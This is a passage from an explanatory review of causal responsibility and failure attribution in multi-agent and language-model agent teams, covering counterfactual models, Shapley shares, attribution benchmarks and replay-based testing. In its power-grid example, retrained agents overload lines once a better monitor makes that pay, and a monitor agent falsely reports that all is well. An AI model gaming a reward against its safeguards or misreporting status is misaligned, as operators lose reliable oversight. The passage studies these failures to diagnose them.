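The players in these games used only their remaining cards, the prize and whether their team was ahead. The requirement is much harder to apply to a language model whose information state is a long conversation. Any earlier change that alters even one word of the conversation changes the information state. Every later action by that agent would then go to the witness set, including actions it would have taken anyway. The definition includes no rule for deciding which differences in the text matter, so an investigator would have to choose.

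### One changed action, one new policy, or a retrained team

Rerunning the evening without A's overload assumes that B would have kept the policy it had. An operator who wants to prevent the next blackout may have to drop that assumption. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- Would the grid have stayed up that evening if one agent had acted differently and every policy had stayed the same?
- How often would the grid fail if the operator replaced one agent's policy and left the others as they are?
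- How often would it fail if the operator replaced that policy and the other agents then retrained?

Suppose that A and B no longer watch each other. An agent gains 2 units of reward each time it overloads its line, and each agent loses 10 if there is a blackout. The monitor fails to cut the load on half of the evenings when it should. If B holds back, an overload by A gains it 2 units but adds a 50% chance of losing 10, so A does better by holding back too. Both agents have learned to hold back, though each still overloads its line by mistake on one evening in 20. At least one overload therefore occurs on about 98 evenings in 1,000, and about 49 of those evenings end in a blackout.

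On any of those 49 evenings, a halt would have prevented the blackout, so the operator installs a better monitor that fails only one time in ten. If A and B keep their policies, the number of blackouts falls from 49 to about 10. But an overload now earns 2 units and adds only a 10% chance of losing 10, so overloading raises an agent's expected reward. After retraining, both agents overload their lines every evening, and the grid goes down whenever the monitor fails. This happens on 100 evenings in 1,000, about twice as many as with the old monitor.

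The framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. After an intervention of the later kind, the agents still react to what they see, but they follow the same policies. If the intervention comes first, they can choose different policies because of it, as when agents are retrained with the change in place.

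Their models contain variables for the events and for each agent's decision rule, or policy. Arrows between the policies show which agents' best policies depend on which others. A's best policy depends on B's, and B's on A's, so the policies form a loop even though the events of a single evening do not. A loop can have more than one solution. Game theorists call a set of policies a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own.

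With the old monitor, there is one equilibrium in which both agents hold back and another in which both overload their lines every evening. The second is an equilibrium because if B overloads, A adds no further risk by joining in. The grid would then go down on 500 evenings in 1,000. So after retraining, the new monitor raises the number of blackouts from 49 to 100 if the agents had been holding back, and lowers it from 500 to 100 if they had been overloading. Hammond and colleagues deal with multiple equilibria by asking whether a claim holds in all of them.

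Agents may also learn of a change at different times or not at all. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to agents that each know about only some of the interventions. If only A's developer hears about the new monitor, only A has a reason to change its policy, and that change is enough to produce the 100 blackouts.

Real learned agents may not reach an equilibrium, and two training runs can produce different policies. Hammond and colleagues let the modeller assume other ways of choosing policies, but someone still has to know which one fits. The practical alternative is to retrain the team several times with the proposed repair in place. Establishing what caused a past blackout requires none of this, because the agents were not retrained that evening. If an agent was learning as it went, its information state can include what it had learned so far.

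### Several answers that fit the same data

Even when every policy stays the same, chance can make it unclear what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Suppose B's policy is partly random, and B overloads its line on 60% of evenings when A does and on 50% of evenings when A holds back. One evening both agents overload their lines and the monitor is silent. These percentages don't determine whether B would have overloaded its line that evening if A had held back.

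We can model B's randomness as the roll of a ten-sided die. When A overloads its line, B overloads its own on rolls 1 to 6. When A holds back, B overloads its line on five of the ten rolls, but we can't tell from the data which five. Both agents overloaded their lines that evening, so the roll was from 1 to 6.

| If A holds back, B overloads its line on | Chance that B would still have done so | Chance that A's restraint would have saved the grid |
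|---|---|---|
| rolls 1 to 5 | 5/6, or 83% | 17% |
| rolls 6 to 10 | 1/6, or 17% | 83% |
| rolls 1 to 5 of a fresh die | 1/2, or 50% | 50% |

All three versions of B overload their lines at the same rates, on 60% of evenings in one situation and 50% in the other. Watching B for another thousand evenings would not tell them apart, and neither would an experiment that switches A's overloads on and off, because nobody can see what B does in both situations on the same roll. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when, as here, two models can have the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities but give different values for it.

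Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic choose between the possible answers with a Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced for this purpose. The model adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the investigator works out which random numbers fit what happened, keeps them, changes the probabilities and finds which outcome now has the highest total.

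With only two outcomes, the winner depends on the difference between the two random draws, and raising an outcome's probability widens the range of differences for which it wins. The model therefore gives the answer in the table's first row, a 17% chance that A's restraint would have saved the grid. The formula for the probability of necessity gives the same figure, 1 − 0.5/0.6, if we assume that an overload by A never stops B from overloading its line.

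The argument for Gumbel-max is that it has a property called counterfactual stability. If a change makes the outcome that occurred more likely relative to some other outcome, it should not switch the result to that other outcome. The table's second row breaks this rule. On rolls 7 to 10, B holds back when A overloads its line. If A held back instead, B would be more likely to hold back overall, but on those rolls B would overload its line.

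That rule is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a different one, noise monotonicity, under which the possible outcomes are ordered and a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. The paper shows that this assumption does not limit which probabilities a model can represent, so observed frequencies can neither contradict nor confirm it. An investigator who has only observed frequencies should report the whole range, here from 17% to 83%.

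An operator of software agents may be able to record the random numbers they use. B's program then determines which numbers lead to an overload, although the weather and other outside events remain uncertain. But two programmers could map those numbers to actions differently and still produce agents that behave identically in every test. It would be strange if A's legal responsibility depended on which programmer wrote B's sampling code.

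### Searching through several agents' choices

The search for causes also becomes harder, because each change can alter every later choice. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in many game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree replaces the action one agent would have taken at a particular moment with a different action. The program can then test the change or add another at a later moment.

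A change scores well if it gives some agent a high degree of responsibility, or if it brings the losing team closer to winning. The program spends most of its time on branches with high scores but sometimes tries neglected ones. Once a set of changes has reversed the result, the program stops adding to it.

They tested the program on team versions of three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. For each size of game, they took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and ran the program ten times on each. They compared its degrees of responsibility with the exact values, except in the largest games, where they had only lower bounds. They measured computation in simulated game steps and limited the combined size of the cause and the witness set to four.

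| Game | Steps for exhaustive search | Most steps tree search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre, 10 cards each | over 10 billion | 420,000 |
| Spades, 10 cards each | over 6.2 billion | 350,000 |

The figures for exhaustive search are for the individual games that required the most computation. The program reached the exact degrees, or the known lower bounds, in 96% of runs on 13-card Goofspiel and in every run on the other games.

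In those tests, the program knew every noise value. When it didn't, the researchers drew ten sets of noise values that fitted the recorded game and averaged the results. The largest error in any agent's degree was then at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs. An error of 0.25 is large for a number between 0 and 1, since it could turn a degree of 1/2 into 1/4. More computing would not have fixed this, because even with enough steps to solve most of the sampled games exactly, the program got the degrees wrong for many of the real games. The samples also came from a Gumbel-max model, so the error figures don't account for the possibility that this model is wrong.

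The players followed fixed rules written by the researchers. The savings should carry over to learned agents if the investigator can run their policies quickly. A step in a card game takes almost no time, but a step by a language-model agent may take seconds. At one second per step, 420,000 steps would take almost five days.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can look harmful or helpful only because of how someone else would have responded to it. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider an AI system and a clinician who treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The AI recommends treatments, and the clinician can override them. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it and the patient dies. In a simulation, the patient survives if the AI recommends treatment E instead. But E may be no better than C, because the clinician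 might have been so alarmed by E that she overrode it with another treatment, which saved the patient.

To separate these possibilities, the method compares three simulated worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and the clinician and the AI respond as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, as it did.
3. The AI does what it did in world 2, but the clinician does what she did in world 1.

The difference between worlds 2 and 3 is the clinician-specific effect. If the patient survives in world 3, the clinician's response was enough to save him without any change in what the AI recommended.

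An older approach, path-specific effects, instead blocks treatment E from reaching the patient and keeps the AI's later recommendations as they were. This misses some reactions. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. If E never reaches the patient, she has nothing new to react to, so the calculated effect is always zero. In world 1, E reaches the patient, and the clinician can react to the result. In their simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that much of an action's effect often ran through other agents.

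Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total effect of a changed action into a part that runs through the agents' later actions and a part that runs through the state of the world. In one simulated case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment failed. Giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The calculation has two stages:

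- Keep the ventilation, but let the clinician and the AI take the later actions they would have taken after the drugs. The chance of success rises from 0 to 37.4%.
- Now change the treatment at step 10 as well. The chance rises from 37.4% to 82%.

So about 46% of the effect runs through the agents and 54% through the patient's condition. These shares could be different if the treatment changed first and the agents' later actions second, and neither order is more correct.

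The 2024 paper then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. It suggests using the result to blame people only for what they could have foreseen. For example, a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could hardly have predicted its later recommendations, so she would bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the ventilation instead of all of it.

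The larger experiment used 600 failed treatments in a sepsis simulator, with eight possible treatments per round and up to 20 rounds. The researchers selected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the clinician's effect and the AI's effect separately, the sum could differ from the joint effect by as much as 95%. Shapley values are defined so that the shares add up to the joint effect, so the fact that they do is not evidence that the shares are right. The clinician's share fell as she trusted the AI more and reached zero when she never overrode it, which is a better sign that the shares are right.

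In the other experiment, a language model acted as a planner, telling two robots in a simulated grid which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. The robots had been trained to follow its instructions. The researchers forced one robot to disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner detected the change and sent the robot to the green delivery point. Yet the disobedient robot received the agents' entire share of the effect, and the planner received none.

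The zero arises because the method sets every agent's later actions directly when it calculates the shares, so an instruction has nothing left to influence. Any agent that only sends messages will get zero for its reactions, however much the others depend on them. This is a serious limitation for teams of language-model agents, where a coordinating agent may only send messages. A separate experiment avoids the problem by changing one of the planner's own instructions and measuring the total effect.

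All these figures come from simulations with few agents and at most a few dozen steps. They also depend on noise monotonicity, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that real systems often violate such assumptions. It suggests calculating ranges instead of single numbers, though the parts might then not add up to the total.

### What a group of agents could have prevented

An investigator often has one recorded accident and no access to the agents' policies. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing policies with safe ones. For each moment in the record, the method lets some agents switch to the safest available action while the others repeat what they did. From the next moment on, all the agents act as safely as possible. The method then divides responsibility among the agents using the Shapley value. It was tested on three types of road accident in a driving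 simulator.

On the evening when B was watching A's line, this method would clear B, because the grid would have stayed up if A had held back and both agents had then acted safely. With B's real policy, the grid would still have gone down, because B was ready to overload its line as soon as A stopped. Niu and colleagues' method considers what the agents could have done, which may be what a court wants to know, but an operator who relied on it to choose a repair would overlook B.

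*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two ideas while keeping the other agents' real policies. It turns a structural causal model into a game in which the agents move in causal order. It shows that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have avoided it, provided that everyone else behaves as the model prescribes. On the grid, A alone has no such strategy, because B would take over. A and B together have one, and so does the monitor.

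The equivalence holds only for groups with no unnecessary members, so it doesn't apply to A and M together. The published proof omits a check for unnecessary members when it goes from strategy to cause. For causes that require a witness set, the investigator has to know the witness set already, and so can't use the game to find those causes.

The proof that causes and strategies are equivalent also assumes that the game involves no chance and no loops between the agents. A Dec-POMDP has both, so the proof does not cover it. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, lists both as open problems. She suggests using games with random transitions to handle chance and adding time to the model to handle loops.

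## How reliably can the decisive step be found in a team of language-model agents?

When a team of language-model agents fails, the investigator has no equations for the agents and often can't run their policies, but she does have the trace, which may contain more than a hundred messages and tool calls. She wants to know which agent made the mistake that ruined the run, and at which step. Researchers call this problem "failure attribution". An obvious shortcut is to give the trace to another language model and ask it for the agent and the step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well that works and released its test cases as a benchmark called Who&When.

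The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The agents had to answer questions that take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a new team for the question. The other 58 runs used Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

Zhang and colleagues define the mistake to look for as follows. Write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep all the earlier steps and adjust the later ones. Then

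(i, t) is a decisive error if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

A decisive error is therefore a single action that is a but-for cause, so neither overload on the original evening of the blackout would qualify.

Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions change "to ensure correctness", which would also repair every later mistake. Suppose B skips a log entry at the first step and A overloads its line at the fifth. Correcting the log entry and everything after it would save the grid, so the skipped entry would count as the decisive error even though it was harmless. In practice, three experts read the logs and judged which mistake had made each run fail.

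### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model judge the log:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

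The best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, achieved both, but with different methods. The all-at-once method had the best agent score but named the right step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. The step-by-step method had the best step score but named the right agent only 32.1% of the time. Both best scores are averages over the two parts of the benchmark and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

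All three methods were least accurate on long logs, identifying the decisive step in close to 0% of Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps. An investigator who only needs to know roughly where to look would do better, since all-at-once came within five steps of the labelled step in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. Each method also correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error across all the Magentic-One runs, which may be all an operator needs to decide which agent to improve first.

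### Where the scores stand now

The prompt caused some of the early failures. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the instructions the human annotators had followed. With the correct answer available, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs then rose from 6% to 24%.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that looks for the decisive step without seeing the correct answer. It starts from the wrong final answer and traces which earlier messages that answer drew on. A program marks where an error entered, where an agent passed it on or corrected it, and where agents repeated themselves without making progress, then selects up to four suspect steps. A language model judges whether correcting each one would have saved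 the run, but the method doesn't rerun the system to check.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs, including 44 by a single coding agent. Their best method lets a model look up any step in the trace and propose up to three suspect steps. The method then changes the input at each suspect step and reruns the next three steps to see whether the problem comes back.

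In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for failure attribution and tested it on TracerTraj, a benchmark of coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. Some of the failures in TracerTraj come from faults that researchers planted.

| Benchmark | Method | Correct answer shown? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average of both parts | All-at-once, Zhang and colleagues | average of yes and no | 53.5% | 8.7% |
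| Who&When, average of both parts | Step-by-step, Zhang and colleagues | average of yes and no | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 58 Magentic-One runs | Liao and colleagues | no | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 runs by program-built teams | Liao and colleagues | no | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Chen and colleagues, with short reruns | yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Chen and colleagues, with short reruns | no | 60.6% | 27.6% |
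| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | no | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The best methods have improved a great deal since 2025, but on naturally occurring failures they still miss the labelled step at least half the time. The step scores on the two parts of Who&When need different baselines, because random guessing finds 19.1% of the steps in the short logs of the program-built teams but only 4.2% in the long Magentic-One logs. The 32.8% score is therefore the more impressive result relative to chance.

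Small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Liao and colleagues report a gain of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best method on the Magentic-One runs, which is two runs out of 58. They also took the scores of some competing methods from the published papers, and Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of three of those methods.

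It isn't clear how much a newer model helps. On the Magentic-One runs, Liao and colleagues' method found 25% to 29% of the decisive steps with three newer models, fewer than it found with GPT-4o. The researchers may have fitted their prompts to GPT-4o. On TracerTraj, the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7% of the steps, about half as many as the specially trained model.

### Two definitions that blame different agents

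The scores on Who&When and TraceElephant are not directly comparable, because the two benchmarks define the decisive step differently. Consider an evening on which only A overloads its line:

1. A misreads the limit on its line and overloads it.
2. B checks its own line, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone.
3. M sees that A's line is overheating but reports that all is well and does not cut the load.
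4. The grid goes down.

Correcting A at step 1 would have saved the grid, and so would correcting M at step 3. Who&When selects the earliest such error, which is A's at step 1. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead look for "the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable". That point is M's error at step 3, because M could still have cut the load after step 1.

A method that always picks the first mistake would be scored correct on this trace under one benchmark and incorrect under the other. {A} and {M} are both minimal preventing sets, so both answers are right about what would have saved the grid. The operator can use the earliest error to find where the trouble began and the point of no return to find which safeguard failed last.

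Chen and colleagues' definition also has a gap. Formally, failure is inevitable once every continuation the system could produce ends in failure. But they add that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run still counts as recoverable until that agent misses it. Suppose a software fault made M unable to cut the load. Then nothing could have saved the grid after step 1, so the decisive step is A's under the formal definition, but it is still M's under the added rule because catching overloads was M's job. Operators need to know whether a monitor made a bad decision or had no working switch, and they can't learn that from the label "M, step 3".

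Randomness creates another problem for the formal definition. A language model that picks its words partly at random might recover from almost any mistake once in a thousand runs. If one such recovery is enough to show that failure wasn't inevitable, the decisive step moves towards the end of the trace.

### How far to trust the labels

Every score in the table measures agreement with labels that are hard to produce. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and, according to Ma and colleagues, disagreed about 20% of the time on average before they discussed the cases. TraceElephant's three annotators also reached consensus by discussion. Agreement between their initial, independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement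 and 1 is perfect agreement.

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the runs, this isn't enough to identify the failure reliably. For example, if M reports that all is well, the investigator can't tell whether M ignored a temperature reading or never received one. On TraceElephant, a model that could see only the agents' outputs found 17% of the decisive steps. When it could also see their inputs and a description of the team, it found 30%. Operators who want to investigate failures should therefore store what each agent reads as well as what it writes.

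Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 of the Magentic-One labels and found 14 uncertain, in some cases because the run contained several attempts, each with its own error. In seven cases, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. They then compared how often models agreed with the two groups of labels.

| Model | 15 labels they accepted | 14 labels they doubted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
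| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

GPT-5's answers may match bad labels less often because it is better at finding errors. But the groups are small, and Ma and colleagues noticed the problem while comparing the models' answers with the labels. They may have been more likely to doubt a label when a model's answer differed from it.

Planting the error avoids much of this trouble. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts a mistake. The researchers know where the mistake is, and they know from the original run that the team could succeed without it. But planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

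A method can also score well by exploiting a pattern in the labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on some existing test sets. On failures whose decisive step Canale and Soulis could confirm by replay, the same strategy did hardly better than chance.

### Changing a step and running the rest again

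A label is an opinion about what would have happened if the step had been different. An investigator can test that opinion by replaying the run: restore the system to its state just before the suspect step, change the step and let the agents continue. The other agents respond to the change as they normally would, so the result includes any compensation by them, such as B overloading its own line when A does not.

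Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, automates this for teams with a coordinating agent:

1. A language model divides the trace into attempts. A new attempt begins whenever the team makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. The model turns its suspicion into an edit, either a new plan or a new instruction from the coordinator to another agent.
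4. The system restores the saved state, inserts the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times for each edit.

If at least two of the three reruns succeed, DoVer counts the suspicion as validated. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents carried out the edited instruction in at least two reruns. If they did, and those reruns got more than 20% further through the known steps of the solution, the suspicion counts as partly validated. If they carried out the instruction but did not get more than 20% further, it counts as refuted. All other cases are inconclusive.

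In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. A judge that only read the log could have made the same misdiagnosis without anyone noticing.

| Questions | Edits tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
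|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from AssistantBench and GAIA. On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, a different team of agents succeeded in 49% of its reruns. All these success rates are percentages of reruns, each made after an edit. A failed run received up to four edits on average, depending on the questions, so the rates don't show what share of failed runs the method repaired.

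On the harder questions, most edits were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry them out. In one case, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. The suspicion behind the edit may have been right, but DoVer couldn't test it by editing messages.

Some of the successes may also be luck. Ma and colleagues needed saved states, which the published Who&When logs don't contain, so they first reran all 57 questions from the beginning. In five of those runs, Magentic-One succeeded without any edit on questions it had failed before. The questions it failed twice are probably harder than average, so luck would explain fewer successes among them. Still, the 17.6% success rate includes any rerun that would have succeeded without the edit.

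### Repairs that contain the answer

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test steps without first asking a model for a suspect. Their method deals with single agents, so its results don't show how well it would handle agents that react to one another. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three slightly corrected versions. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

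1 if at least one of the three versions turns the failure into a success, and 0 if none does

Among the successful versions, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 | 52.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 | 41.2% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 32 | 21.9% |
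| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 335 | 149 | 44.5% |

For most of these benchmarks, "repaired" means that a language model predicted success. Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected Python programs but used predictions for the two web benchmarks. For GSM8K, the main text describes predictions and the appendix describes execution. They therefore confirmed at most 374 of the 555 repairs by running them, and only 201 if the GSM8K repairs were predicted. The Python figures are also inconsistent, since the paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, for 947 problems. A manual check of 30 repairs on each web benchmark suggested that the predictions were right 91% of the time on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp.

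A more basic problem is that an edit can make a run succeed even if the edited step didn't cause the failure. Suppose a team has to find the year a bridge opened. One agent finds the right web page, a second misreads 1937 as 1932, a third checks the format and a fourth reports the answer. If an investigator replaces the third agent's message with "the year is 1937", the run succeeds. The same edit would work on the fourth agent's message, and probably on the first agent's. Only the second agent made the original mistake, but all four steps would then get a score of 1, because each edit gives the team a correct answer to repeat.

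CausalFlow is vulnerable to this problem because its repair prompt contains the correct answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method without the answer. Performance hardly changed on GSM8K and improved by 6.4 percentage points on MBPP, where running the program provides an independent check. It fell by 6 points on MedBrowseComp and by 21 points on SealQA Hard. The full method had repaired only 21.9% of the failures on SealQA Hard, so if the 21-point drop is in that same repair rate, the method repaired almost none of them without the answer.

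An investigator can reduce the problem by limiting what an edit may contain. Canale and Soulis allow one replacement action, such as looking up a document or issuing a refund. They remove any free text so that the model proposing the edit can't pass advice to the agent. That model is told that the run failed but not why. It could still work out the right refund itself and put it into the action. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that an effective repair need not be the earliest cause.

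### Luck between one run and the next

Two reruns from the same saved state can end differently even if nobody changes anything, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the output of models on a provider's servers varies even with this randomness set to zero, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. Shah found that a model running locally, handling one request at a time with fixed random numbers, replayed exactly.

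Fixed random numbers are less helpful once the investigator has changed a step. The agents then read different text, so the same numbers no longer lead to matching choices. Reruns show how often the change helps from that point on, but not whether it would have prevented the failure in this particular run.

To separate an edit's effect from luck, Canale and Soulis use a placebo. They run the agent five times from the suspect step with the edit and five times with its original action, then calculate

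causal repair = success rate with the edit − success rate with the original action

They tested this in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they could restore every state exactly. They began with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had also failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They restarted each failed run five times with the agent's own action unchanged, and 16 of the 78 succeeded in at least two of the five restarts. An investigator who had edited one of those 16 runs and seen it succeed could easily have credited the edit.

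Canale and Soulis discarded the 16 and used the other 62 to compare 13 recent models. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so blaming the last step by default doesn't work here. These runs each involved one agent, and a repair in a team may have to survive the actions of several agents.

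### When an innocent step appears to matter

Shah's method has the agent choose again at a given step, under the same policy, and then continues the run, so it doesn't need a corrected action. If a new choice often avoids the failure, the outcome was sensitive to what happened from that step on.

This can make a step appear to have caused the failure when it did not. An example is the evening when only A overloaded its line. We assume that A does so in 40% of such situations and that M fails to cut the load in 30% of overloads. The investigator reruns the trace from each step.

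| Agent that chooses again | What stays as it was | Chance that the grid still goes down |
|---|---|---|
| A, at step 1 | nothing | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |
| B, at step 2 | A's overload | 30% |
| M, at step 3 | A's overload and B's restraint | 30% |

B's choice makes no difference in this example. When B chooses again, the grid survives 70% of the time, but only because the rerun also gives M another chance to cut the load.

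Shah picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. After that step, choosing again no longer helps. In this example, that step is M's at step 3. This answer fits TraceElephant's definition but not Who&When's, so such a replay method would score poorly on Who&When for traces like this one, however accurate its reruns were.

The answer also depends on the number of reruns. If M's decision had only a small effect, a few reruns might miss it, and the method would name an earlier step. If the investigator tests many late steps, one of them may appear to have an effect by chance. Shah reports a confidence interval with every effect, but has checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes. In one model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The two steps had nearly equal estimated Shapley values, 0.44 and 0.45, while the step-by-step effects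 added up to more than the true total.

### How many repeats a claim needs

CausalFlow accepts a step if any of three edits works, and DoVer accepts a suspicion if two of three reruns succeed. If a run can succeed by luck after a useless edit, and every rerun is independent, these rules have very different rates of false alarms.

| Chance of success by luck | At least one of three | At least two of three |
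|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |

If a run has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, testing every step of a 30-step run under the first rule would flag about eight steps even if no single step mattered. The second rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more real causes. An edit that saves the run 60% of the time would fail the two-of-three test about a third of the time.

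Comparing edited reruns with unedited ones also requires enough data. Suppose an investigator does five reruns with the edit and five without, and four of the ten succeed. If the edit made no difference, all four successes would fall in the edited group only about 2% of the time, so that result is fairly convincing for a single edit. With three successes, all three would fall in the edited group about 8% of the time, which makes that result weak evidence.

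Detecting smaller effects takes many more reruns. The next table gives the approximate number needed to detect an improvement four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, if unedited runs succeed 10% of the time.

| Success rate with the edit | Reruns with the edit | Reruns without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 |

Testing 30 steps instead of one roughly doubles these numbers for each step, because the investigator needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare. For an edit that raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, she would need about 7,000 reruns to test all 30 steps. If a model judge first narrowed the candidates to three steps, about 470 would be enough. Judges that read the log are useful for choosing which steps to test, even if they often can't name the exact one. But the reruns can't find the right step if the judge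 left it out.

A program can make the list with less computation by learning from earlier replays. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained one to predict which events would prove most influential in a replay. It uses 13 features, including an event's position in the flow of messages and whether later steps relied on it from memory. On kinds of trace it had not seen before, its top five events included 93% of those that replay ranked highest. Five random picks would have included 45%, so the task was easier than it appears from the 93% alone. The replays it learned from removed one event at a time and measured what changed. They could not test the effect of an omission, such as M never ordering a halt, because the trace contains no event to remove.

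## Can joint causes, omissions and blameless accidents be told apart?

A method that changes one step at a time finds no cause for the original blackout. A's overload and B's were each enough to bring the grid down, so removing only one doesn't prevent the blackout. The monitor's silence left no step in the trace to change. CausalFlow, the method of Bonagiri and colleagues, would therefore give every step a score of 0.

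Now suppose that neither agent overloaded its line, and that lightning brought the grid down and the monitor couldn't have prevented it. Every step scores 0 again, so the investigator can't tell from the scores whether two agents were to blame or none were.

Having to name exactly one culprit causes different errors. The table compares the two approaches, leaving the monitor aside.

| Evening | Changing one step at a time | Naming one culprit |
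|---|---|---|
| Both agents overload, and either overload is enough | finds nothing | leaves out A or B |
| Both agents overload, and the grid fails only because both did | finds A and B | leaves out A or B |
| Lightning strikes | finds nothing | blames an innocent agent |

Even when changing one step at a time finds both causes, the sizes of their effects are hard to interpret. Shah points out that if a failure happens only when two steps combine, correcting either one averts it, so their effects add up to about 2. If the agent also chooses again at the other step, each effect may shrink to about 0.

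Real traces raise the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues found that any one of several edits could fix the same failed run. Five of the 14 Who&When labels they doubted involved poor coordination between agents. In one run, naming only one agent would be incomplete, because the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

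A fixed rule can settle such cases by picking one cause, but the other is still a cause. When A alone overloads its line and M misses the overload, the rule from Chen and colleagues picks M, and the finding leaves out A.

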